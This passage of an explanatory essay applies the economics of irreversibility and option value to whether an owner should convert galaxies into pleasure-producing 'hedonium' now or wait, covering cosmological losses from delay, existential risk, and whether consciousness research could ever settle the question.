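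Few enthusiasts for hedonium hold a view like that. Their case for converting galaxies depends on value continuing to grow with resources. The closer value is to being proportional to resources, the closer they are to the all-or-nothing case, where the irreversibility effect is a theorem. In the example with two designs, an owner with proportional value would keep the whole stock unconverted until she knew which one worked. People who expect most of the value to come from the first few star systems have more reason to convert those early, but less reason to care about the rest.

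De Lara looks for the conditions on preferences that make the precautionary effect hold for every possible signal. Epstein's test uses the difference between the best expected value J at two levels of x. J is always convex in beliefs, but the difference between two convex functions may be convex, concave, or neither. De Lara finds a geometric condition under which the difference is convex or concave, and uses it to explain results from several earlier models, including a consumption and savings problem, the emissions model of Gollier and colleagues, and the problem of eating a cake of unknown size. In each of these three, the risk-averse value function must satisfy an equation relating its slope at one point to its slope at another. He concludes that preferences giving the effect for all signals appear to belong to a restricted class.

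His conclusion is about guarantees that hold for every signal. The algebra in the square-root example shows that the owner converts less when she expects one particular signal, a test that reveals the truth. It doesn't show that every less reliable test would have the same effect. She would have to work out her best x for the test she actually expects.

Like the corn example, all of these models assume that the information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. Graham-Tomasi says that his results are undermined in cases such as oil under a wilderness, where people have to develop some of the land to find out how much oil is there. Learning about hedonium might also require converting some matter. Consider an owner with proportional value whose credence in the favoured theory is only 0.2. If she expects no news, converting is worth 0.2 and she prefers the alternative use, which is worth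 0.3 today. Now suppose that converting 1 per cent of the stock would reveal the truth, and that β is 0.9. The pilot is worth 0.01 × 0.2, and the rest of the stock is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), for a total of about 0.39. The prospect of learning therefore leads her to convert a little now, when she would otherwise convert nothing.

### When holding also destroys something

Arrow, Fisher and Henry treated development as permanent and preservation as a choice that people could revisit. Climate economists had to give up that asymmetry. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses a conflict between two kinds of irreversible mistake. If the damage from warming might be permanent, people who expect to learn more may want to emit less now. But money spent on pollution-control equipment cannot be recovered if warming proves mild, so they may also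 want to invest less in that equipment until they know more.

Economists had often cited the irreversibility effect as a reason for cutting emissions sooner. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his analysis does not establish whether the effect applies. They derived a different sufficient condition. Gollier and colleagues add that the usual constraint, that emissions cannot be negative, may rarely matter. The more likely problem is that high emissions today will force very large cuts later. In their model, the direction of the effect depends on the shape of the value function and is basically the same with or without the constraint.

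The direction also depends on which choice involves the sunk investment. Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, model long-lived polluting infrastructure such as coal-fired power stations. Climate policy discourages building it, which makes short-term emission cuts larger. Baldwin et al. call this an "irreversibility effect", but they mean something different from Henry.

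Holding matter back is irreversible too, because the potential it loses during the wait can't be recovered. How much cosmic matter would lose is a question for physics, but even without that figure, we can use the method in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) to work out when the loss changes the effect of expected learning.

Fisher and Hanemann consider a lake where failing to control pollution may do permanent damage, which they call a sin of omission. They compare what later information would be worth if the authorities controlled pollution now with what it would be worth if they did not. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for control if information is worth more after control, and weakens it if information is worth less. In what Fisher and Hanemann call a critical period, failing to act now means that acting later could never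 be worthwhile. Information is then worth nothing if the authorities fail to act, so the prospect of learning favours control. But if the damage sets in only after a delay, they can still use some information after doing nothing, and the result is ambiguous. Fisher and Hanemann expect that information will ordinarily be worth more after control, but they leave that question to case studies.

In the running example, information is worth 0.12β to an owner who holds and nothing to one who converts, so it always favours holding, although less strongly as β falls. That can change if she can salvage something from a slab that turns out to feel nothing. Suppose she could dismantle the slab and recover 70 per cent of the value of the alternative use, while unconverted stock would retain only 60 per cent of its value. Learning the truth would then be worth 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.084 if she converts today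 and 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072 if she holds, so the prospect of learning slightly strengthens the case for converting.

With proportional value and these payoffs, news favours holding only if β is greater than the share she could salvage. That share seems likely to be low if conversion uses up most of the matter's energy. It could be higher if the builders captured energy that would otherwise escape from stars and stored most of it.

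## What does waiting cost when the resource is measured in galaxies?

In the running example, an owner who expects certain news should hold if β, the surviving fraction, is above 0.833, so she can lose up to a sixth of what the stock could have been worth. How many years she can wait depends on what happens to unused stars and galaxies, and to her, in the meantime.

### Lives per second and parts per billion

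Bostrom (2003) measured the loss from delay in human lives. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run 10³⁸ human minds at once, and each century of delay in settling it forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ a second. If only biological people count, and ten billion of them can live around an average star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second. Advocates of hedonium would estimate a greater loss, because simulating a whole human life uses more computation than is needed to produce the same pleasure.

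Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, expresses the same delay as a share of what people could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing sent from Earth today will ever reach the most distant galaxies. Light that leaves now can eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, a region of about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year a year, on a scale that leaves out the general expansion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by roughly one part in 5 billion a year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach each year.

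| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost | Surviving fraction β | Best choice in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.9998 | Hold |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.998 | Hold |
| 100 million years | 2% | 0.98 | Hold |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | about 0.8 | Close to the threshold |
| 10 billion years | about 80% | about 0.2 | Convert now |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies | almost 0 | Convert now |

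The table uses Ord's rounded losses. His radius figures give a loss of about 17 per cent after a billion years, which would put β almost exactly at the owner's threshold.

He assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy stays constant. If the acceleration did not last, there would be no limit on how many galaxies people could reach, and this loss would disappear. If dark energy grew denser instead, it could tear galaxies apart after a finite time, and an owner who waited too long would lose everything.

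Losing three galaxies a year sounds more urgent than losing one part in 5 billion, but they are the same loss. The rule for waiting depends on the proportion. If the stock consists of N galaxies, converting now is worth 0.6N and holding for certain news is worth 0.72βN, so N cancels when the two are compared. A larger stock raises the gain from knowledge and the loss from delay in the same proportion. With 20 billion galaxies, immediate knowledge of the truth would be worth 0.12 × 20 billion, equivalent to 2.4 billion galaxies of successful hedonium, while each year spent finding it out would lose about three galaxies.

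The absolute size of the loss does matter when it is compared with something that doesn't grow with the stock. Bostrom observes that, on a utilitarian view, hardly any charity could match the value of settling the supercluster one second sooner. But when he compares delay with the risk of never settling it, both sides grow with the stock, and he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord estimates that it would take 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the stock.

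Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any outcome that permanently and drastically limits the potential of life from Earth. Filling the supercluster with machinery that feels nothing would be such an outcome. His argument for putting safety ahead of speed therefore also supports checking the theory of consciousness before converting matter, if the theory can be checked.

### Expanding while holding

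Nearly all of the loss in the table comes from not sending probes. An owner could send them now, take possession of distant galaxies and leave the galaxies unconverted. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) cites their earlier calculation that one solar system's resources could launch probes to effectively every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe, with only a small investment at each destination.

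Because the galaxies are so far away, much of the waiting also wastes nothing. Ord calculates that travellers moving at the speed of light would need about 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies. Probes bound for the other half can't convert anything before then, so their makers need not decide yet what the probes will build, as long as a later message can catch up with them, which it can if they travel slower than light. Probes averaging 80 per cent of light speed would eventually reach about half of the region that light could reach. On Ord's figures, a radio message could leave more than 3 billion years after them and still reach every galaxy they settle. Only the matter near home would have to sit idle while the owner waited for the news.

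For this to work, the probes would have to leave without instructions to convert matter, then obey those instructions when they arrived. Pearce's self-copying shockwave leaves with instructions to convert and doesn't obey later ones.

A later launch can reach more matter if the extra time produces faster probes. The volume within reach grows with the cube of speed, so a probe that is 1 per cent faster reaches about 3 per cent more matter, while a delay of 100 million years would lose only 2 per cent.

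During the wait, stars keep radiating energy into empty space. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime. According to Ord, dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7 per cent of its mass into light. For a civilization that could do this, letting a star shine for its whole life would waste little more than 1 per cent of the available energy.

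A civilization that could only collect starlight would lose more by waiting. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year of waiting wastes about one part in 10 billion of its light. That is half the rate at which galaxies become unreachable, and the fraction is smaller still for the smallest stars, which last for trillions of years.

If the right kind of matter were scarcer than energy, as it might be if only biological systems can feel pleasure, the main loss to consider would be matter that falls into black holes, because its energy can be recovered but its atoms cannot. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5 per cent of star-forming matter ends up there.

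### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that waiting could multiply the stock's value, not just preserve most of it. To explain why astronomers see no aliens, they suggest that advanced civilizations expanded early, secured their resources and then went dormant until the universe cooled. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Engineers can design computers whose ordinary steps erase nothing, but even these must erase bits to correct errors.

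Over the long run, the coldest thing that can absorb waste heat from computation is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. It is now about 2.7 kelvin and will cool as space expands, reaching a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in some 1.4 trillion years. A joule of energy could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. On this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, used late enough, could power more computation than the mass of the observable universe could if it were used now.

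If pleasure is computational and this estimate is right, β could be as high as 10³⁰. The owner should then wait even if she is certain of her theory and expects to learn nothing.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the conclusion. They argue that erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, from the computer's memory to somewhere else, so the computer uses up room for entropy. This room, which physicists call negentropy, is the gap between how disordered the surrounding matter is and how disordered it could be with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky.

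Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that entropy had to go into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues built a model in which this is true, because the civilization's energy store can do work but cannot absorb entropy. In that model, waiting is beneficial.

But the real universe has plenty of places to put entropy besides the background radiation. Suppose a civilization has a hot body and a cold one. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power the erasures and push the entropy into the cold body, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't affect that number, so the civilization can erase as many bits now as it could in a trillion years.

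The temperature of the sky matters only once the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has run it down to a uniform temperature. It would then do better to let the sky cool before exploiting the remaining temperature difference between the sky and its matter. But as long as it had spare matter, it could avoid waiting by building a container around some of the background radiation and using the contents as another cold body.

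Bennett and colleagues checked with Sandberg that they had summarized his argument fairly. They admit their model is crude, and that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation might overturn the conclusions of both papers. Ord repeats the argument for waiting but treats the gain it predicts as an upper limit, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such low temperatures.

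The objection looks right, and without the factor of 10³⁰ the owner gets no bonus for waiting. The same is true if the hedonium is biological, because Bennett and colleagues extend their reasoning to every activity that uses negentropy. Leaving the factor out of the running example is also cautious, because including it would only strengthen the case for holding matter back.

The exchange does have two practical consequences. First, releasing waste heat into the open sky today loses capacity that the hardware's builders could have kept by storing the heat in matter they control, so careless early conversion wastes more than it seems to. Second, the owner has another reason to secure matter early, whether or not she converts it.

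### Why ore is different

Gold in the ground also keeps its value, but it does so because the profit from extracting it rises at the rate of interest, as Hotelling's rule states. Suppose gold sells for 100, a typical mine spends 40 to extract it, and interest is 5 per cent. The profit is 60 this year and 63 next year. Next year's profit is worth 60 today, so the mine's β is 1.

Costello and Kolstad prove that if a mine's expected cost, including environmental damage, is the same as everyone else's, any uncertainty about the damage justifies waiting to learn more. A cheaper mine loses a little by waiting. If it can extract the gold for 30, its profit rises from 70 to 73, but 73 next year is worth only 69.5 today. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the information comes soon enough and is likely enough to change the decision.

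Hotelling's rule depends on a market where buyers bid up the price of a shrinking supply, and there is no such market for galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, one galaxy of bliss is worth no more after people have used up the others. The owner's stock keeps its value only because the physical losses are slow and she cares as much about later pleasure as about earlier pleasure. If she discounted later pleasure at 5 per cent a year, no rising price would offset the discount, and her decision would look much more like the one about the dam.

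### Disaster, theft and impatience

Economists can add up all these losses in a single loss rate, ρ, the fraction of potential value lost for each year of holding. If ρ is constant, the surviving fraction after T years is β = e^(−ρT). The owner can wait for certain news as long as β stays above her threshold. In the running example the threshold is 0.6 / 0.72, so the longest tolerable wait is

T = ln(0.72 / 0.6) / ρ = 0.182 / ρ.

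If Ord's one part in 5 billion per year is the only loss, that is about 910 million years. It would be longer if she expanded while holding matter back.

Disaster is a much larger risk than delay itself. An EA Forum entry on astronomical waste gives illustrative figures in which a decade's delay loses perhaps a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over that decade loses a thousandth in expectation. That risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year, and at that rate the owner's longest tolerable wait falls to about 1,800 years.

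This counts every disaster as a loss from waiting, which is an overstatement if conversion would not have helped. If a war would wreck hedonium and idle matter alike, before the hedonium had produced much of its pleasure, the owner would lose about as much either way. But if a plague killed everyone and left self-maintaining hedonium running, the whole risk would count against holding matter back.

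The yearly risk may also fall. Ord points out that a civilization spread over many planets and galaxies would be much harder to destroy. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system which slowly keeps adding backup copies has some chance of lasting forever.

How long the owner can wait can depend far more on how fast the risk falls than on how large it is today. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and halves every 1,000 years, the yearly risks add up to only about 0.144 over all time, which is less than the 0.182 she can tolerate. Counting the loss of galaxies as well, she could wait about 190 million years. If the risk took 1,500 years to halve, the total would exceed 0.182 and she could wait only about 4,000 years.

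She could also survive but lose control of the stock to a rival on Earth or another civilization. Sandberg and colleagues expect a dormant civilization to leave automatic guards behind. They think defenders would probably win, because an attacker can bring only a small fraction of what the defenders have at home. But an attacker may be able to draw on resources from a growing region during the war.

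An owner who loses control of the stock may not lose all its value. If the yearly chance of a rival taking it were 1 in 10,000, and the rival would use it for ordinary lives worth 0.3, the owner could wait about 3,400 years. The owner's descendants might also keep control and choose badly, but that risk depends more on their values than on how long they hold the stock.

Impatience can shorten the wait further. If the owner values pleasure 1 per cent less for each year of delay, her longest tolerable wait is 18 years. Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons why an advanced civilization might discount much less. Part of ordinary discounting allows for the chance of not surviving to enjoy a benefit, a risk that ρ already includes. A civilization that could switch itself off would not experience the wait. Discounting may also make sense for things that people buy and sell but not for well-being.

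A high discount rate also undermines the reason to convert galaxies. At 1 per cent a year, pleasure 2,000 years from now counts for about two billionths as much as pleasure today. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so an owner who discounts at that rate has no reason to care what happens to it.

Bostrom also considers the view that we should care mainly about people already alive. On that view, speed matters more, because those people will die of old age during the wait. But there is also little reason to make hedonium at all, since its pleasures would belong to beings who would not otherwise exist.

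### The longest tolerable wait

The formula for T also gives waiting times for the other cases above. All of them assume the news is certain to arrive at the end of the wait, which is a large assumption when the question is about consciousness. Neither Ord nor the EA Forum entry applies its rates this way.

| Case | Loss of galaxies only (1 in 5 billion a year) | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
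|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 910 million years | 180,000 years | 1,800 years | 18 years |
| Credence of 0.95 | 78 million years | 16,000 years | 160 years | under 2 years |
| Wrong theory means suffering | about 3 billion years | 590,000 years | 5,900 years | 59 years |
| Almost worthless alternative | 3.3 million years | 670 years | 7 years | 24 days |
| Second design worth 0.9 if the first fails | about 2.35 billion years | 470,000 years | 4,700 years | 47 years |

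If the expansion of the universe is the only source of loss, the owner in every row can wait for millions of years. Even the enthusiast with the almost worthless alternative can wait more than 3 million years before expansion removes as much as she is willing to lose.

At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the same enthusiast should wait no more than seven years, even if the research is certain to give her the answer. If she also expects it to provide a good second design when the first one fails, her limit rises to 4,700 years. How long she should wait depends much less on the size of the universe than on how dangerous the wait is and what else she could do with the matter if she turned out to be wrong.

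## What would have to be learned about consciousness, and would waiting reveal it?

At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the owner in the running example can wait about 1,800 years for certain news. The wait is useful only if somebody can discover whether hardware that nobody has built would feel anything, whether the feeling would be good, how intense it would be, and whether a second copy would add anything to the first.

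### What the news would have to settle

Researchers have many theories about which things feel anything. In 2022, Bayne and Anil Seth listed 22 theories grounded in the biology of the brain, as Bayne (2025) recalls in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Robert Kuhn, who included a wider range of theories, counted more than 200 in 2024.

Researchers have done much less to test theories of consciousness on pleasure and pain. For *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) sorted 45 experiments that bear on these theories. Participants looked at emotionally neutral material in 32 of them, and none used content that felt good or bad. With the loosest way of counting, 6 out of 57 did. The reviewers picked this small sample by hand, so these figures are not rates for the whole field. They also point out that "liking" something and "wanting"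 it can occur separately in the brain. A designer who copied the brain's reward circuitry might therefore produce craving without enjoyment.

Estimates of intensity are cruder still. In *Consciousness and Competition*, a ForeCast podcast interview, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the human brain at very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and treats computation as a loose measure of the amount of experience. Bostrom allowed up to 10¹⁷ for simulating a brain. By that measure, the same machine would have a hundred times as much experience under Carlsmith's figure as under Bostrom's upper one.

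An error of that size could change the owner's decision. Suppose that if the favoured theory is right, conversion is equally likely to be worth 1.9 or 0.1, which still averages 1. If she learned only that the theory was right, she would convert. If she also learned that the intensity was low, she would choose the alternative use, worth 0.3. Holding would be worth 0.78β if she expected to learn both the truth of the theory and the intensity, and 0.72β if she expected to learn only the former. Learning the intensity therefore adds half as much as learning whether the theory is true.

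The plan also assumes that each identical copy adds value. If two machines running exactly the same program produce only one experience, a galaxy of identical slabs is worth no more than a single slab. To add value, builders would have to make the slabs differ, and so depart from the best design. Human subjects provide no direct evidence about whether identical copies have separate experiences, because no two people have identical brains in identical states.

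### Why evidence from people transfers poorly

Scientists who study consciousness rely on people who can tell them what they experience, but the act of reporting can affect the brain activity they measure. When each eye sees a different picture, perception flips between the two, and Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige cite work in which frontal brain activity tracked the act of reporting a flip rather than the flip itself. Some researchers therefore avoid asking for reports, but then they no longer know for certain what the participant experienced.

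This problem is much worse for hedonium. Bostrom's version leaves out language and memory to save resources, so it could not report anything. Builders could attach a speech system, but a machine can claim to be conscious whether or not it is. SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* quotes the philosopher Tom McClelland on letters he receives in which chatbots plead that they are conscious.

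Even if human reports were perfect, they would all come from people who have both a certain kind of mental organization and a living brain. A scientist who thinks that the organization is enough and one who thinks that it produces experience only in living tissue expect the same result from every experiment on people, so no such experiment should favor either view. More data from human brains would help the owner decide which organization matters, but not whether chips with that organization feel anything.

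McClelland (2024) bases *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* on this difficulty. Scientists have learned about consciousness by studying conscious organisms, which allows cautious judgments about other animals. He argues that extending those judgments to AI runs into an "epistemic wall." He thinks functionalists and biological naturalists both claim more than the evidence supports, and that someone who follows the evidence strictly should give no verdict on whether AI is conscious.

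### The strongest test so far

The Cogitate Consortium brings together supporters of two rival theories and researchers with no stake in either. The theories are integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, which applies the idea of a shared workspace to the brain. Supporters of both agreed in advance on the predictions and the criteria for failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the main results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*).

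The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for particular targets. The pictures were clear enough to see consciously. The researchers tracked blood flow in the brains of 120 people, recorded magnetic fields outside the heads of another 102, and used electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who were epilepsy patients. For the first two groups, they tuned their methods on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

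Supporters of integrated information theory expected regions at the back of the brain to hold the experience and stay synchronized for as long as it lasted. Workspace theorists expected the prefrontal cortex, at the front, to broadcast the content. They predicted a short burst of activity there, called ignition, when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

| What the teams tested | Integrated information theory (back of the brain) | Global neuronal workspace theory (front of the brain) |
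|---|---|---|
| Can analysts read what the person sees from the activity there? | Yes. In the electrode data they told faces from objects with over 95% accuracy, and could also tell which way a face pointed | Partly. They told faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, but found little or no trace of which way a face pointed |
| Does the activity follow the experience over time? | Partly. 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture did, but the information about which way a face pointed faded | No. There was a burst when the picture appeared, but none of 655 electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
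| Do the predicted regions synchronize? | No. Synchrony was brief | Not on the measure agreed in advance, though a later exploratory measure found some |

Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. They consider the missing burst when a picture disappears the most direct challenge to workspace theory, because people plainly notice the screen go blank. The evidence against integrated information theory is less secure, because the relevant analysis used only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The missing burst is harder to explain away, because the same method found such bursts elsewhere in the brain.

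They declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence for themselves. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige conclude that the project succeeded as a method but did not reduce the number of theories still in contention.

The owner of the stock learns even less from it. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about which parts of the brain carry it out. A theorist could place the workspace in a different part of the brain without changing the core. Only the core of either theory applies to a slab of hedonium, which has no prefrontal cortex and no back of the brain.

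### The quarrel afterwards

The consortium announced its first results in 2023. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* describes the bet between the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers that was settled that year. Koch had bet in 1998 that researchers would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and he conceded.

Many experts then signed an open letter arguing that integrated information theory was not scientific, according to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*. IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) defended that charge in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, arguing that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge critically in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and looked for lessons for the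 field in the clash.

If the critics are right that nobody can test the theory, the owner would have to keep whatever credence she had in it and expect no evidence ever to change it. She should not reduce her credence to zero, because an untestable theory might still be true.

More tests are coming. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in monkeys and mice, in which researchers will intervene in the brain as well as record from it. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a test of whether differences in the brain's wiring distort people's sense of space even where no neurons are active, as integrated information theory implies. Neither group appears to have published results yet. The Cogitate team may also have more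 to report. According to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026), it devised two experiments, and the *Nature* paper covers one.

All of these experiments use living brains, so none would help settle whether organization is enough for consciousness or must be in living tissue.

### Could the question stay open for good?

McClelland calls his position "hard-ish" agnosticism. He thinks a few more experiments of the usual kind will not settle whether an AI is conscious, but he does not claim that nobody could ever find out. Philosophers who disagree with him about how to respond accept much of his view of the problem. A white paper by Susan Schneider, Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues, introduced in Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025), opens by acknowledging that scientists and philosophers are uncertain whether and when an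 AI is conscious.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige summarize the unfolding argument. Engineers can "unfold" a network whose signals loop back on themselves into one whose signals only travel forward. The two networks give the same output for every input, including any reports of experience. According to integrated information theory, however, the first may be conscious and the second not, because their causal structures differ. No behavioural experiment could then show that the theory was right. The theory's defenders reply that behaviour is not the only evidence that matters.

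The argument is a problem for more than one theory. To refute a theory of consciousness, scientists need a way to tell, independently of that theory, whether experience is present. They can use people's reports for this, but they have no equivalent for hedonium.

McClelland's agnosticism still allows conditional verdicts about whether a system's experience would be good or bad if it had any. Suppose research settled only that. The owner's credence that the experience is pleasant, given that the theory behind the design is right, was 0.9, so she would have a one-in-ten chance of learning that the design is bad and keeping the matter for its alternative use, worth 0.3. Quasi-option value would be 0.03β, a quarter of the usual figure, and waiting would be better only if β were above about 0.95. Now suppose that, if the theory is right, a bad design would produce suffering worth −0.5 instead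 of nothing. Her credence in the theory is 0.8, so the chance of suffering is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and converting now is worth 0.6 − 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.56. Waiting is worth 0.63β in both cases, so quasi-option value rises to 0.07β and the threshold for β falls to 0.56 / 0.63, or about 0.89.

### Reasons to expect an answer

Some people expect scientists to make progress by ruling out theories. The owner only needs them to rule out enough that the remaining theories imply the same thing about her slab. This is much easier than agreeing on one theory, and experiments like Cogitate's could help.

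Eliminating theories of consciousness is slower than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined ten accounts of how content becomes conscious and found that nine make explicit or implied predictions about the same kind of brain signal. A failed prediction therefore counts against several theories at once without showing which of them is wrong. Second, each theory that ties consciousness to a system's organization has two versions, one that applies to any material and one that applies only to living tissue. Experiments on humans can eliminate both versions together, but not just one of them.

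Functionalists think argument can settle this last distinction. Carlsmith asks people to imagine discovering that their brain is an ordinary computer made of gold, then replacing it part by part with silver while it runs the same program. They would not notice any change, because whatever process lets them tell that they are conscious does not detect gold and would work the same way in silver. If the brain's makers had chosen between the metals by tossing a coin, it would also be strange to think that a person with a gold brain was lucky to be conscious.

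Carlsmith finds this convincing for gold and silver, but he is cautious about real brains because neurons may depend on so many details of their chemistry that no substitute part would fit. His example is ATP, the molecule that cells use for energy, which the rest of the brain has developed around. He also takes seriously the point that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. But he thinks it is a mistake to jump from these complications to the conclusion that biology is special, and he finds the arguments for that conclusion very weak.

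The argument supports whole copies better than hedonium. The silver brain runs the same program as the gold one, but a slab of hedonium runs a program that leaves out most of what a person does. An owner persuaded by Carlsmith should be fairly confident that a faithful digital copy of a happy person is happy. She would still need brain research to learn how much of the program she can leave out without losing the happiness.

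Illusionists hold that consciousness, in the sense of a private inner feel beyond what the brain does, does not exist, and that brains only represent themselves as having it. On this view, there is no hidden fact about the slab to discover. Once engineers have described everything the slab does, its owner has to decide which of those processes she values. Waiting may help her think about that, but she can't settle it by measurement.

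| View | What would settle the matter | Would waiting bring it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Finding which computations produce pleasure in people, then checking the slab's program | Probably, through brain research |
| Integrated information theory | Measuring the slab's causal structure | Engineers might manage the measurement, but the theory itself may stay in dispute |
| Biological naturalism | Finding what it is about living tissue that matters | Perhaps in part, by comparing living things |
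| McClelland's agnosticism | A kind of evidence that nobody has yet | No route is in sight |
| Illusionism | A full description of what the slab does, followed by a judgment about what to value | The description, yes |

The table is less encouraging to a functionalist owner than it looks. In the running example, information is valuable only because it could show that the favoured theory is wrong. Her slab could feel nothing either because her design fails by functionalist standards or because functionalism is false. Brain research can reveal the first problem, which she would be glad to know about, but probably not the second, since a biological naturalist would expect the same findings as a functionalist.

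New philosophical arguments could still change her mind, and so could a discovery whose timing nobody can plan. Carlsmith, for example, imagines aliens made of different materials who use their own word, "Blargle", exactly as people use "consciousness". If they had come up with the idea independently, that would be evidence that experience does not require Earth's kind of biology.

### News that comes only from building

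The owner would learn from most brain research, or from meeting aliens, whether or not they converted any matter. Economists call this passive learning, and De Lara's model assumes it, as do nearly all models of the irreversibility effect. But people can learn some facts about a technology only by building it, which is called active learning.

In 1984, the economist A. Myrick Freeman, and separately Jon Miller and Frank Lad, pointed out that development can itself produce the information. Someone who expects to learn by developing may therefore have a reason to develop more now, the reverse of the usual advice. Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1987 that quasi-option value still cannot be negative if it means the value of information to someone who has kept the land undeveloped. The information from development is then a separate benefit of developing.

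The running example shows how the two kinds of learning differ. If the owner converts a share x today and then learns the truth, the news is worth

0.12β(1 − x),

because she can apply it only to the matter she has left. With passive learning, this value falls steadily as she converts more. Now suppose the news comes only if she converts at least 1 per cent. Its value is zero below 1 per cent, jumps to about 0.119β there, and then declines to zero when she has converted everything.

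With β at 0.9, a 1 per cent trial is worth about 0.65 to her, compared with 0.6 for converting everything now and 0.54 for holding everything and learning nothing. She should run the smallest trial that would give her the answer. This trial is also a way of waiting, since it leaves 99 per cent of the stock unconverted.

The pull toward building can be much stronger. The owner whose credence in the favoured theory was only 0.2 would take the alternative use, worth 0.3, if she expected no news. With a trial that uses a share k of the stock, she gets

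0.2k + 0.9 × 0.44 × (1 − k),

which is more than 0.3 as long as k is below about 0.49. If no smaller trial would work, she should convert nearly half the stock into something that she thinks will probably feel nothing, in order to find out what to do with the other half.

These figures assume that the owner can tell whether the trial slab feels pleasure and that the result also holds for the rest of the stock. The first assumption is the weaker one. Engineers could check that a slab runs the intended program, but functionalists and biological naturalists both expect it to. If nothing about the slab favors one view over the other, her credence stays at 0.6 and the trial has no value to her as evidence about consciousness.

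A trial inside a living person would add her own report, but that report would not show whether a simulation is conscious. In the interview with Carlsmith, his host imagines a patient whose surgeons replace her brain with a computer that simulates it. She wakes up and says that she feels the same as before. A working simulation would produce those words whether or not it was conscious. If it worked badly, she would report a change, which both sides also expect. Carlsmith thinks the most natural view is that the patient is conscious, but that is a judgment about the case, not a finding from the surgery.

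Even if someone invents a reliable test for consciousness in a small slab, its result might not hold at a large scale. According to integrated information theory, experience belongs to whichever network has the maximum of integrated information, so connecting many slabs might merge their experiences or end them. Testing one slab also wouldn't show whether the experiences of identical copies add up.

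Suppose the result carries over to the large case with probability r and otherwise gives no information about it, leaving her credence at 0.6. A bad result then lowers her credence to 0.6 × (1 − r). She prefers conversion as long as her credence is above 0.3, so if r is below one half, she would convert the rest even after a bad result, and the trial has no value to her. If r is 0.8, quasi-option value is 0.072β, compared with 0.12β for a result that is certain to carry over. Waiting for the result is then better than converting everything now only if β is above about 0.89.

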